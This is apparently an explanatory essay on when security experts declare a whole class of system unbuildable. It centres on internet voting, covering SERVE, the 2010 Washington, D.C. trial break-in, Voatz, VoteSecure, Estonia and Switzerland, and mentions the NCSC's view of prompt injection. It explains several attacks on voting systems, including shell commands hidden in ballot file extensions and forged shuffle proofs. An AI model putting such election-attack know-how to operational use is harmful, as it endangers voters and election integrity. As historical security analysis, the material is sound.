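# When security experts call a whole kind of system unbuildable, and what happens next

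## What it means to call a kind of system unbuildable

Computer-security experts mostly find faults in particular products, which the makers then repair. Occasionally they make a much larger claim, that nobody can build a safe product of a certain kind. In January 2026, twenty-one computer scientists signed *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*, a statement from CITP, Princeton University's technology-policy centre. They wrote that no known or foreseeable technology can make internet voting secure. A month earlier, David C, a technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never fully stop prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI system will read.

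Both are category verdicts, meaning judgements that no design for a given application can be adequately secure. Experts have passed similar verdicts on copy protection for films and music, software that hides its own workings, police access to encrypted messages, and web browsers that run programs written by strangers. Builders went ahead in all of these fields, with very different results.

If a bank's website has a bug that shows one customer another's balance, the bank fixes the bug and online banking continues. A category verdict would be the broader claim that no bank can protect a payment made from a computer that a thief already controls. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, discussed this situation in an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017). He pointed out that encrypting the connection to the bank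 makes no difference if the thief is on the customer's machine, and that a 20-character password changed four times a day doesn't help if a keylogger records every keystroke.

The home computer here is an endpoint, a device at the edge of a system and outside the designer's control. The bank did not choose it, cannot inspect it, and has to act on what it sends.

How much this matters depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what the system must protect. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out the internet's standard threat model for people who write its technical standards (RFCs). It assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network and can read, delete, alter or forge anything in transit, but that the machines at either end have not been compromised. Protection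 after an endpoint has been compromised is "extraordinarily difficult", though a good design can limit the damage. Under this threat model a well-encrypted banking site is safe. The same site, with the same code, fails if the attacker controls the customer's computer. Many disagreements about whether something is "secure" are between people who make different assumptions about where the attacker is.

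The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk left after security measures are in place. For a bank, that risk is largely financial. The bank can refund the victims, add up the cost and decide whether the business is still worth having.

Experts can give drastic advice without calling a whole kind of system unbuildable. In January 2020 the Dutch cyber-security centre advised companies to switch off their Citrix software, which let staff work remotely, because of a security hole Citrix had disclosed a month earlier. In *Uncertainty in security*, an inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam, Dekker (2025) recalls how hard this advice hit the country. But the advice concerned only one company's product, not other ways of working remotely.

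### Grounds for a verdict

Experts sometimes call a kind of system unbuildable because of a mathematical proof that nothing can meet a given definition. Nobody can overturn a correct proof, although reviewers occasionally find a mistake in a published one. People usually get past a proof by building something it doesn't cover. Böhme (2024) explains in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* that a formal guarantee covers certain properties, within a certain model, under certain assumptions.

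Böhme's example is the safety proof for seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the program at the core of an operating system, and it controls what other programs can reach. seL4 is small, at about 8,700 lines of code, and its developers wrote some 200,000 lines of proof to show, among other things, that it does not leak information between programs. Four years after the confidentiality proof, researchers published Spectre, an attack that recovers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to do its work. Although the proof contained no error, it did not cover this attack because its model of the machine left out timing.

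An impossibility proof rules out only systems that satisfy one exact definition, and an engineer may find that a slightly weaker system does what customers wanted. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) makes the general point that a proof can guarantee things only about a mathematical system, and that it takes observation to learn how far those guarantees carry over to a real one. Anyone relying on an impossibility proof therefore needs to check whether the property in the theorem is the one people need.

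Most verdicts that a whole kind of system is unbuildable rest on an argument from structure. The expert identifies a feature that every design of that kind shares, such as a vote that has to pass through the voter's own phone, and argues that any design with that feature will have the same weakness. The phrase "no known or foreseeable technology" belongs to this kind of argument. Anyone can check the claim about known technology by reading the literature, but the claim about foreseeable technology is a forecast of what other people will invent, and experts have been wrong about that before.

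The classic example comes from cryptography, where until the 1970s the accepted view was that two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key by a secret route, such as a courier. Merkle's *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels*, published in 1978, showed that they could agree on a key even if an eavesdropper heard everything they sent. One party sends a large number of puzzles, each of which takes a fair amount of work to solve and contains a key and an identifying number. The other party picks one puzzle at random, solves it, and announces the identifying number found inside. The sender looks up the key that goes with that number, and both parties then have the same key. The eavesdropper does not know which puzzle was chosen and on average must solve half of them. If there are a million puzzles and each takes a million steps to solve, the two parties do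 about a million steps each and the eavesdropper does about 500 billion.

When Merkle first submitted the work, in 1975, an anonymous cryptography expert advised the journal against it. In a review that Merkle later made public, the expert wrote that experience showed it was "extremely dangerous to transmit key information in the clear". That was a fair summary of experience, but it rested on an unstated assumption that agreeing on a key requires one party to send it. A structural argument fails when someone finds an assumption like that and builds a design without it. Even then, the design is secure only against the attackers in its threat model. Merkle's method defends against someone who only listens, a weaker attacker than the one Rescorla and Korver have in mind.

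The remaining ground is a judgement that the residual risk outweighs the benefit. David C reasons this way in the prompt-injection warning: if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor place to use the technology. Such a judgement can change without any new discovery, because the benefit can grow or the stakes can fall, for instance if the bank caps what a customer can send to a new payee. The same voting software might be too risky for electing a parliament but sensible for a tennis club choosing its treasurer. Experts who agree on every technical fact can still weigh the risk and benefit differently, and it also matters who bears the risk. Dekker observes that software makers decide for themselves when a product is secure enough to sell, while its users have to accept the uncertainty that follows.

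Real verdicts tend to mix these grounds. The title of the voting statement contains both a technical finding ("insecure") and advice ("should not be used in public elections"), and a reader could accept either without the other.

### Ways for a verdict to hold

When security experts call a whole kind of system unbuildable, they can be right in at least three senses. People who look back at an old warning usually ask whether the experts were right, but that question is too broad to separate these senses.

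The claim that a kind of system is unbuildable can hold in three ways. It holds technically if, years later, researchers can still break new designs in the way the experts described, or the designers concede that they have no remedy. It holds in its consequences if real attackers use the weakness and people suffer serious losses. It holds as advice if governments and companies follow it, either by not building the system or by keeping it away from the uses the experts warned about.

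A system can be weak for years without coming to harm. Herley reports having used a six-letter, all-lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, though it was weak by the usual standards the whole time. Attackers may never have tried it, or may have had easier ways to make money. We therefore can't reliably predict harm from a lasting weakness, or conclude from a decade without harm that the weakness has gone.

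If everyone heeds a warning and nobody builds the system, no attack on it can occur, so the absence of harm doesn't show whether the verdict was right. Some harm also goes undetected. The signers of the voting statement fear that a few people could change votes without detection, in which case a stolen election might look the same from outside as an honest one.

Every case below faces all three questions.

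### Can anything show such a verdict to be wrong?

A more basic worry about category verdicts is that no evidence could count against them. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, raises this worry about everyday protective measures such as password rules, but the argument applies more broadly.

Let Y be the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes. If thieves empty an account, we know it was not in Y, but if they haven't, we can't conclude that it is, because they may still do so later. A claim that a system is secure covers an unlimited future, so observation can disprove it but no period of observation is long enough to confirm it.

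No evidence can refute the claim that a protection X is necessary for security, even if the claim is false. Refuting it would take a secure system that lacks X, and nobody can ever observe that a system is secure. The claim that X is sufficient for security can be refuted, because a single successful attack on a system with X would show that it is false.

Herley goes through the obvious escapes and closes most of them:

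- *Prove the necessity mathematically.* The proof needs a premise about what attackers can do. If a designer wrongly assumes that attackers cannot do something, a successful attack will eventually expose the mistake. If a designer wrongly assumes that they can, nothing ever will.
- *Talk about what can happen instead of what will.* Nobody can observe that an event is impossible, either.
- *Claim only that X improves security.* Suppose people with X and people without it fare equally well. The defender of X can reply that passengers on ships with and without lifeboats also fare equally well until a ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a fair comparison would take millions of users and several years.

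As a result, protections only accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. Herley's most striking example is the rule that people should use a different password for every account. Someone who followed it from memory for 100 accounts, using random passwords of moderate strength, would have to remember 4,525 random bits, about as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi. The rule began as a sensible way to stop one kind of attack and became a requirement that nobody could meet. Nine years later, Dekker finds the same asymmetry in large organisations, where it is easy to persuade managers to add a security control but hard to persuade them to remove one.

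Calling a whole kind of system unbuildable is the form of claim Herley distrusts. To say that no internet voting system is secure is to say that staying off the internet is necessary for a secure election. Only a secure internet voting system could refute that claim, and nobody can exhibit one. This problem came up in the comments under the Princeton statement, where a reader objected that the signers had failed to mention Estonia, where citizens vote online. A signer replied with several technical points and added that past success does not guarantee future success, which is true but would be equally true after another fifty years of uneventful elections.

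None of this makes the verdicts false, and Herley says that an untestable measure may still have value. The objection is that people who rely on untestable claims have left themselves no way to learn that they are wrong. In the 2017 interview, Herley suggests asking experts what evidence would change their minds.

A claim that a kind of system is unbuildable is easier to test if it names an attacker and the attacker's goal. "Online banking is insecure" is too vague to test. A better version is "If a thief controls the customer's computer, no bank can stop the thief from redirecting a payment without the customer noticing." A bank could try to refute this by posting each customer a small device with its own screen, which shows the payee and the amount and approves the payment only when the customer presses a button. Testers could then infect the computer on purpose and check whether they can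 redirect a payment without the customer noticing. If the design survives, the claim is wrong. Its proponents may then argue that no bank can stop a thief who also tampers with the device, but that is clearly a different claim with a different threat model.

Herley's own paper allows that some of these claims can be tested. People can observe whether a system meets a list of defined goals, and a claim becomes testable once its author states the conditions under which a protection should make a visible difference. A deadline also makes a claim testable, because a prediction of serious fraud within ten years can turn out to be false. A condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" does not, because the claim's author can stretch it to fit any outcome.

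Other writers consider this relativity normal for the field. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) treats every security claim as relative to a particular system and model of attack, either of which may need refining later. Böhme agrees with Herley and van Oorschot that nobody can prove a real system invulnerable, and proposes to improve security gradually by using each successful attack to repair both the system and the method used to judge it safe.

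Part of Herley's objection still holds after the rewriting. Stating a threat model makes the verdict testable within that model, but the choice of model still rests on an assumption about what attackers can do, and no observation can refute that kind of assumption. This would not much trouble Spring, Moore and Pym (2017). In *Practicing a Science of Security*, they regard falsification as an outdated test of good science, which philosophers have largely replaced with questions about how well the evidence supports an explanation. They note that meteorologists cannot create hurricanes on demand but still learn a great deal about them from structured observation.

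Herley's argument seems right for category verdicts, with one qualification. Nobody can refute the assumption that thieves take over home computers, but many people can confirm it, because it happens all the time. A verdict based on attacks that investigators have already seen is better supported than one based on an imagined attacker, even though Herley's argument applies equally to both.

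## The case against internet voting in the United States

The Princeton statement of January 2026 repeats a conclusion that four computer scientists gave the Pentagon in 2004. Two of the four, David Jefferson and Barbara Simons, signed both. The Pentagon was then about to let Americans abroad vote from any Windows computer with an internet connection, through the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE). A trial in 2000 had collected votes from 84 people (Garamone, 2004, *Defense Department axing Internet voting plans*). SERVE was supposed to handle up to 100,000 people, and its backers hoped to extend it eventually to about six million voters overseas and in the armed forces.

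The programme's managers had asked ten security experts to review it, and four of them published their own report before the panel had finished (Government Executive, *Voted Down*, 2004). In that report, *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)*, Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues (2004) objected mainly to the use of the internet and home computers, though they also found faults specific to the product, such as secret software and the lack of any paper record. They considered many variations on SERVE and couldn't recommend any. They praised the engineers, doubted that another team would do better, and concluded that the Pentagon had taken on "an essentially impossible task".

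One of the attacks they described needs no access to the voter's computer. The attacker lures the voter to a fake site that relays everything to and from the real one, which lets the attacker see how the person votes. If the attacker likes the vote, it goes through. Otherwise the attacker fakes the rest of the session, and the voter sees a normal confirmation even though the vote never reached the real site.

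The four also said in advance that a smooth election would not change their minds, because a successful attack might leave no trace. Herley objects to this kind of claim, but they had a practical reason for making it. A trial that seemed to go well would encourage the Pentagon to expand the system, and a larger system would be a more valuable target.

On January 30, 2004, ten days after the report, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz cancelled SERVE for the November election. A spokeswoman said that Wolfowitz would reconsider only if researchers could prove that the system would preserve the integrity of the vote. The Pentagon first planned to continue SERVE as an experiment without real ballots, but by the end of March it had dropped that plan too, as Keating (2004) reported in *Pentagon Drops Plan To Test Internet Voting*.

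### Washington invites attackers

SERVE never faced an attacker. In 2010 Washington, D.C., built a voting website for its overseas voters and, before using it in a real election, held a mock election that anyone could try to hack. *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012) describes how a team of four from the University of Michigan took over the site.

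Voters downloaded a ballot as a PDF, marked it and uploaded it, and the server then ran a command to encrypt the file. That command included the file's extension, which the voter could choose. The programmers had put the file name inside double quotation marks where they needed single ones, so the server would run any instruction hidden in the extension. The team could control the server by uploading ballots with instructions in their file names.

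In 2010, Washington, D.C. invited the public to attack a trial version of its internet voting system. Within 48 hours of the launch, a team from the University of Michigan had almost complete control of the server. They replaced every ballot with one of their own and changed the software so that it would replace later ballots too. They could also tell how nearly everyone had voted, because the server kept an unencrypted copy of each ballot. They also found a 937-page document left on the server with voters' login details for the real election, which was due to start within days.

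The attackers left a sign of their intrusion by making the "thank you" page play the University of Michigan's fight song. Washington officials shut the servers down about 36 hours after the attack ended, apparently because someone on a mailing list had asked what song the site played after people voted. The city's intrusion-detection equipment had missed the attack because it couldn't read encrypted connections. The city stopped plans to accept ballots online that year but still let overseas voters download blank ballots to print and mail.

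The misplaced quotation mark was a fault in one product, and the city could have fixed it in minutes. Wolchok and colleagues draw a broader conclusion because a web application has many places for such a mistake and an attacker needs only one. The city's slow response supports their conclusion as much as the break-in does, because a quieter attacker could have stayed much longer. But the trial tested only the servers and the network around them, and the team never needed to attack a voter's computer.

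### Voatz

In 2018 West Virginia became the first state to let some voters cast ballots in a federal election with a phone app, Voatz. Its makers said a blockchain protected the votes. Many computers keep a blockchain jointly, which makes it hard for any one of them to change an entry unnoticed.

Because Voatz had not published a detailed design of its voting system, Specter, Koppel and Weitzner took apart its Android app and built a substitute server to test it against. Their 2020 MIT analysis, *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*, found that an attacker with full control of the phone could disable the app's malware scanner with four lines of code and then submit a different vote while the app showed the voter's own choice. An attacker who controlled the company's server could change votes before they reached the blockchain. Someone merely watching the network might be able to work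 out how a person had voted, despite the encryption.

Voatz replied that the researchers had studied a version at least 27 releases old, which no election had used. Specter and colleagues say they took the version in Google's app store on January 1, 2020. They never saw the real server, so their conclusions about it depend on assumptions, which they tried to make favourable to the company. A newer release could have fixed some of the flaws, but Voatz still would not have controlled its users' phones, and no blockchain can protect a vote that someone changes before it reaches the blockchain.

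West Virginia dropped the Voatz app for its May 2020 primary. But a new state law required electronic ballots for people with physical disabilities, so officials chose another online system, from Democracy Live (Associated Press, *After damaging report, W.Va. moves away from voting app*; MIT CSAIL, *West Virginia will no longer use voting app Voatz*). The state thus treated the findings as a reason to stop using Voatz, but not to stop internet voting.

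In 2018, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, recommended against any return of marked ballots over the internet "until and unless very robust guarantees of security and verifiability" are in place. This sets a condition for allowing it but doesn't specify how robust the guarantees must be. The recommendation appears in *Consensus Studies Examining Internet Voting* (2024), a compilation by Verified Voting, a campaign group founded by computer scientists.

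A working group at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion in 2022. Its task was to write standards for returning ballots online, and it decided that it couldn't responsibly do so. The conclusion is more persuasive because Tusk Philanthropies, which campaigns for voting by phone, paid for the work.

### The argument, premise by premise

The verdict on internet voting combines four premises.

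Malware infects voters' phones and computers, and election officials can't prevent it. Encrypting the connection protects these voters no better than it protects Herley's bank customer. Jefferson (2014), in *If I Can Shop and Bank Online, Why Can’t I Vote Online?*, gives the example of Zeus, malware that steals its victim's password when they log in to a bank. The thieves then move money out of the account and fake the online statement to hide the loss. Someone who can fake a bank statement this way could also fake a ballot, so this premise relies on attacks that investigators have already seen.

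Attackers also break into servers, as the Michigan team did. In some places, election staff print the ballots that arrive online and scan them with the paper ones, which also exposes the votes to malware on the county's computers. The voter never sees the printout, and Free Speech For People's *Misleading claims from Bradley Tusk and Mobile Voting Project* (2026) points out that it will show the attacker's choices if the ballot was changed before printing.

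Internet voting must also preserve the secret ballot. Officials must not know who cast which vote, and voters must not be able to prove how they voted, since otherwise they could sell their votes or give in to threats. Because of this secrecy, nobody can look up a vote afterwards and correct it. Even if officials learn that a particular person's ballot was fraudulent, Jefferson notes, they can't find it to remove it from the count.

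The remaining premise is that one attacker can change many votes. Someone could also steal, alter and re-mail paper ballots, but only one envelope at a time. Four federal agencies, including the FBI, make this comparison in an assessment that accompanied Verified Voting's (2026) testimony to Maryland's legislature. They conclude that an electronic attack could come from anywhere in the world and affect a large number of ballots in seconds.

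Internet voting in public elections is hard to secure because it combines untrustworthy devices with a secret ballot, which nobody may trace to the voter. If a city council votes online and publishes how each member voted, a hacked phone does little harm, because the member will see the wrong vote on the list and object. Malware alone therefore doesn't make internet voting unbuildable when each person's vote is public.

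Designers have tried to avoid this conclusion by removing one of the premises. The SERVE report itself suggested starting from kiosks, which would replace the voter's own computer with one that officials control. Two decades later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a kiosk called CAC-Vote for military bases. It sends the vote over the internet and also prints a paper ballot, which the voter checks and mails. Officials count the electronic vote at once. When the paper ballots arrive, officials use them in a risk-limiting audit, in which they examine a random sample and do a full recount if the sample casts doubt on the result.

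*An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (Appel and Stark, 2024) argues against the design because its security depends on the audit, and only 5% of US voters live in states where such audits can overturn a result. A hacked kiosk could also print the wrong address on envelopes containing votes the attacker opposed, or put the same false vote on the paper and in the electronic record. Appel and Stark would use the kiosk only to identify voters and print ballots for them to mail. This would not be internet voting, but it would solve a problem for soldiers without printers.

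### Letting voters check

The more ambitious approach is to make any change to a vote detectable while keeping votes secret. In an end-to-end verifiable system, voters can confirm that the final count includes their votes, unaltered, without trusting whoever runs the election. The voter's phone encrypts the vote, and the system adds the encrypted vote to a public list. Voters can find their own encrypted votes on the list, and anyone can check a mathematical proof that the announced result matches the list.

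But the phone may have encrypted the wrong vote. Most designs check for this with a test called the Benaloh challenge. After the phone has encrypted a ballot, the voter chooses whether to cast it or challenge it. If the voter challenges it, the phone has to reveal the random numbers it used in the encryption, and a second device uses these to work out which candidate the ballot is for. Malware would have to change the vote before the voter makes this choice, so it risks exposure every time it does so. The voter then discards the challenged ballot and starts again with a new one, because the random numbers would prove to a vote buyer what was in the old one.

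The 21 signatories of the Princeton CITP statement list five weaknesses and say that every system of this kind has at least one of them:

1. Voters have to do the checking with an app, and malware can make that app lie.
2. The system has to be receipt-free, meaning that voters cannot prove to anyone else how they voted. Otherwise a criminal could buy votes online automatically and on a huge scale. But receipt-free systems are complicated and hard to understand.
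3. It is difficult to make a checking app both trustworthy and receipt-free. In the best solutions so far, people check only the votes they discard and cast only votes they haven't checked.
4. The checking app must be separate from the voting app or it adds no protection against malware, and very few voters will take the extra steps.
5. Voters who catch the system cheating can't prove it to officials, so there is no way to resolve the dispute.

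An example shows how the last two weaknesses combine. Suppose that 100,000 people vote, 2% of them check their ballots, and malware changes 5% of the votes. For simplicity, suppose also that those who check are a random sample of voters, that they check the ballots they actually cast, and that their checking apps report the votes accurately.

The malware changes 5,000 of the 100,000 votes, and 2,000 voters check theirs. About 5% of those who check, or 100 people, will find that their vote is wrong, while the other 4,900 changed votes go unnoticed. If every changed vote moves from Smith to Jones, the gap shifts by 10,000, because Smith loses a vote each time Jones gains one. An honest count of 54,500 to 45,500 for Smith becomes 50,500 to 49,500 for Jones.

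The check has worked in the sense that at least one of the 2,000 was almost certain to find a problem. But officials have only the word of 100 people who say the system changed their votes and can't prove it. Correcting those 100 votes would still leave Jones ahead by 800. If officials rerun the election whenever 100 people complain, any losing candidate can force a rerun by finding 100 supporters who are willing to lie. If they don't, the result produced by the malware stands.

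If 7% of people checked, about 350 would find a problem, but they would have no more proof than the 100 did. The 7% comes from research, cited by Appel and Stark, on touchscreen machines that print a paper ballot. Researchers deliberately printed one wrong vote on each ballot, and only 7% of voters reported it. The rate could differ for an app, and a reminder might raise it, but running a second program on another device is harder than reading a piece of paper.

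### The reply from VoteSecure's developers

The Princeton statement was a response to VoteSecure, an end-to-end verifiable protocol that the company Free & Fair released in November 2025. The Mobile Voting Foundation, set up by the phone-voting campaigner Bradley Tusk, paid for VoteSecure and announced that secure mobile voting was "within reach". VoteSecure is a software kit that other companies must build into their products before voters can use it.

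Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, had read the developers' threat model and published a critique, *Mobile Voting Project's vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps*, through Princeton CITP the month after the release. The developers had put hacked phones "Out of Scope", along with the question of what officials should do when many voters report that the system has cheated them. The signatories described further problems in January. VoteSecure lets people check a ballot and then cast it, and they can check it on a PC, where they control the software. They could therefore extract the random numbers from a vote that counts and sell them as proof of how they voted.

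The developers, Joseph Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman, answered that they shared many of the critics' goals, including election integrity and resistance to coercion. They said the disagreement was about "assumptions about what is achievable—and meaningful—in unsupervised voting environments". The signatories summarise this as an admission that every criticism is correct and that the developers don't know how to do better. In the passage the signatories quote, the developers concede less than that, but they don't dispute any technical point.

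In *An open engine for checking ballots*, the developers Kiniry and Zimmerman acknowledge that remote voting puts more software between voters and the result, and that failures may be hard for voters and officials to detect. They also stress that remote voting can help people who can neither reach a polling place nor rely on the mail, and that some Americans already return their ballots by email, fax or website.

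So the two sides may differ mainly about what to compare the system with. A system that lets some people catch some errors is better than an emailed ballot, which gives the voter no way to check anything, but worse than a paper ballot. The signatories worry that officials will take the existence of VoteSecure as permission to offer phone voting to people who could have used paper, and the foundation's publicity gives them some reason to worry.

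### "I bank online, so why can't I vote online?"

Experts once gave much the same warning about online shopping. In January 1996 First Virtual, an early internet payments company, announced that it had written a program that picked out people's credit card numbers as they typed them. It advised people never to type a card number into a computer. First Virtual had a commercial interest in this advice, because its own customers gave their card numbers by telephone. But it was right that malware on the customer's computer could defeat the encryption its competitors relied on.

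People typed in their card numbers anyway, and thieves stole a lot of them. Online shopping grew because the industry could absorb the losses. When a fraudulent payment appears on a statement, the cardholder complains, the bank reverses the payment, and a bank or merchant takes the loss and passes it on through fees and prices. US law limits a credit card holder's loss to $50. The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority put fraud at about 0.03% of the value of card payments in the first half of 2023. That is a lot of money in total, but a small enough share for the business to continue.

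Jefferson argues that the safeguards used in online banking don't work for votes. The bank and the customer both keep records of a payment, and either can use them to settle a dispute. A voter must not have such a record, because they could show it to a vote buyer. A bank can refund a stolen payment, but nobody can compensate a country for having the wrong president, and no insurer can spread that loss across other elections. Wolchok and colleagues make the same comparison and add that detailed transaction logs, which banks use to trace fraud, would reveal how people voted.

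A small rate of fraud also matters much more in an election than in a shop. A shop can lose one payment in a thousand to fraud and hardly notice. Jefferson points out that within about a decade Americans elected a senator, a governor and a president by margins of less than one vote in a thousand. Fraud at the rate seen with cards would affect only 30 votes in 100,000, but nobody could confirm that online voting fraud was that low. Regulators know the rate of card fraud because customers see false payments and report them, and nobody has a comparable way to measure fraud in a secret online ballot.

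I think this answers the objection, but the 1996 warning and the verdict on internet voting still have much in common. Both were technically correct about the endpoint. Home computers remained untrustworthy, but the payments industry found a way to repair the damage afterwards. A designer who wants to overturn the voting verdict would need a similar remedy, one that lets voters show that the system changed their votes without also letting them sell their votes. VoteSecure does not solve this problem, which is known as dispute resolution.

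### Practice in 2026

A small number of Americans vote over the internet. Appel and Stark reported in 2024 that more than half the states let military voters return ballots this way and that, depending on the state, other overseas voters and some people with disabilities can too. Voters often send the ballot as an email attachment. Verified Voting's *Internet Voting FAQ* notes that, unlike voting machines, these systems have no federal standards, testing or certification. The four federal agencies call electronic return "high-risk even with controls in place". They recommend paper, and advise states that allow electronic return to limit it to voters who have no other way to return a ballot.

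That advice accepts a residual risk for a few people who would otherwise lose their vote. It is also easier to defend while few people vote online, because a few hundred ballots are a poor target. Voatz's pilots in federal elections involved about 600 voters, by the company's own count in MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can change votes in an online election app*. None of the researchers above reports that anyone has stolen a real US election by changing votes online, but with so few votes at stake, we can infer little from this about what would happen if millions of people voted by phone.

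Phone voting has not gone much beyond pilots. According to Trail of Bits' *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020), Voatz ran pilots in West Virginia, Denver, Utah County and two Oregon counties before West Virginia switched to Democracy Live. When the Mobile Voting Foundation (2025) released VoteSecure, it said that the vendors Democracy Live and Sequent would start building it into their products in 2026. It also highlighted Democracy Live's plans for local elections in Anchorage, Alaska. Appel objected that all of the foundation's pilots, "past and current", used ordinary internet voting that voters couldn't verify.

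The experts' advice against internet voting has had mixed success. It stopped SERVE and has helped to keep most Americans voting on paper, but it has not stopped states from accepting ballots by email, which lacks even VoteSecure's partial checks, which critics consider inadequate. Estonia and Switzerland have gone much further and use online voting in national elections.

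## Internet voting in use in Estonia, Switzerland and New South Wales

Estonia has let its whole electorate vote online since 2005, when about 2% of those who took part in the local elections did so. The share in local elections rose to 21.2% in 2013 and 31.7% in 2017, according to *Record amount of i-votes given via updated internet voting software* by Cybernetica, the company that builds the system. It reached 46.9% in 2021, according to the e-Governance Academy's *Internet voting is a very sticky method of participating in elections* (2021). In October 2025 it fell slightly to 45.6%, or 270,818 of 594,117 votes, according to the election office's results page, Valimised.ee's *Local elections 2025* (2025).

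### Estonia

Estonians vote online with their national identity card, whose chip holds secret keys protected by PIN codes, or with Mobile-ID, which does the same job on a phone. The voter downloads a program, picks a candidate and enters a PIN. The program encrypts the vote so that only the election officials' key can decrypt it, and the card adds the voter's digital signature. The result is like a postal ballot, with the vote in a plain inner envelope and the voter's name on an outer one. After voting ends, officials remove the signatures before decrypting the votes.

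Nobody can stop an employer or a husband from standing behind someone who votes at home. Estonia therefore lets people vote again. Only the last online vote counts, and a paper ballot replaces any online vote. In 2025 voters could cast that paper ballot until the polls closed at 8 p.m. on election day, according to *Election Week* (2025), the Keskerakond party's guide for its supporters. Voting again protects anyone who can later use their ID card in private for a few minutes.

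Since 2013 voters have also been able to check their votes on a second device. The voting program displays a QR code, which a phone app uses to fetch the encrypted vote from the server and show the candidate's name. Unlike the Benaloh challenge, this checks the vote that counts. It is of limited use to vote buyers, because a buyer who sees the name on the phone can't tell whether the voter will vote again later. A voter who finds the wrong name can also vote again on paper, without having to prove anything to officials. Officials still won't know whether the system falsified that vote, or how many votes it falsified for people who never checked.

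In October 2013 several foreign researchers observed Estonia's local elections. *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (Springall, Finkenauer, Durumeric and colleagues, 2014) describes what they saw. Officials typed passwords in view of cameras, downloaded software over unencrypted connections, and used a personal USB stick to move the results off the counting machine. The team then built a copy of the system in a laboratory and attacked it. In one attack, malware on the voter's computer recorded the PIN and waited until the time allowed for checking the vote had passed. The next time the voter put their ID card in the reader, perhaps for online banking, the malware voted again. In another attack, malware hidden in the software that officials install on the counting server changed the result. The team advised Estonia to stop voting online.

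Estonia's electoral committee answered that nobody could feasibly use these attacks to change a result, and that online voting was safer than paper. The researchers had shown that the attacks worked on a copy of the system, so the dispute was about whether anyone could carry them out unnoticed in a real election. Estonia later replaced the software. Since 2017, auditors have been able to check mathematically that the announced count matches the stored votes, which addresses much of the attack on the counting server but does not protect the voter's own computer. In *Individual Verifiability and Revoting in the Estonian Internet Voting System* (2021), Olivier Pereira showed that malware on that computer could still defeat the new system's phone-based check of a vote by exploiting the right to vote again, without compromising the phone or any server.

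In 2017, weeks before Estonia's local elections, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic warned that the chips in about 750,000 Estonian identity cards had generated weak keys. An attacker could work out a card's secret key from its public one, at a cost the researchers put at up to about $40,000, and then vote as the cardholder. The government let online voting go ahead, arguing that large-scale fraud would cost far too much, and suspended the affected certificates in November, after the election. The argument was reasonable. Internet voting usually worries experts because one attack can change many votes, but here the attacker would have had to pay to break each card separately. The argument did depend on nobody having secretly found a cheaper method.

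On Princeton CITP's page, a signer pointed to these cards in answering a reader's objection about Estonia. The United States has no such card, and Estonians have to trust that the card's makers haven't built in a secret way around its protection. The chip flaw was an accident, but voters depended on the manufacturer in the same way.

Recent official findings are favourable. Estonia's information security agency, RIA, says in *I-voting* (2025) that it detected no attacks on election systems during the 2024 European election, and that nearly 10% of online voters checked their votes, a record. Some browsers briefly flagged the voting program as malware. The Council of Europe's *Local Elections in Estonia* (2025) reports that a 16-member delegation judged the 2025 elections, including online voting, well organised and transparent. Observers can judge how officials behave, as Springall and colleagues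 did, but they can't see what software is running on a voter's laptop.

### Switzerland

Most Swiss voters already vote from home. In September 2026, when nobody in Basel could vote online, 96.3% of voters there cast their ballots in the federal vote by post, according to Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Schlussresultat der eidgenössischen und kantonalen Abstimmung vom 27. September 2026* (2026). Online voting in Switzerland therefore mainly replaces postal voting, where someone else could also watch the voter fill in the ballot.

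The Swiss system deals with hacked phones differently. Each voter receives a sheet of codes by post, with a separate code for every possible answer. After the voter chooses Yes, the system sends back a code, and the voter compares it with the sheet. Malware that changed the vote to No would receive the code for No, and it couldn't display the code for Yes because it has no access to the sheet. A voter who notices a mismatch can stop before confirming and vote by another method. This doesn't need a second device, but voters still have to compare the codes, and whoever generates and prints them has to be honest.

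The Swiss postal service, Swiss Post, planned to let outsiders verify the count as well. Before anyone decrypts the votes, several servers shuffle them in turn to break the link between votes and voters. Each server changes the order and re-encrypts every vote so that it looks different. A dishonest server could insert its own votes, so each server must supply a proof that the votes coming out are the same as those that went in.

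In March 2019 Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that a cheating server could forge this proof. The proof relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes: the server fixes a secret number *m* at the start and must not be able to change it later. In simplified form, the server picks a random number *r* and publishes

C = g^m · h^r

where *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers and the arithmetic is modular, meaning that results wrap around at a set limit. Suppose the server knows a number *x* for which h = g^x. Then C = g^(m + xr), and the server can later claim to have committed to any other number *m′* by announcing

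r′ = r + (m − m′)/x

since m′ + xr′ equals m + xr. The envelope now opens to whatever the server likes. The security of the scheme therefore requires that nobody know *x*, but Swiss Post's software generated its public numbers in a way that let the party generating them know it. The three researchers produced a proof that passed verification even though the votes had changed. The repair was easy, because a program can derive *g* and *h* by a public procedure that leaves no one knowing *x*.

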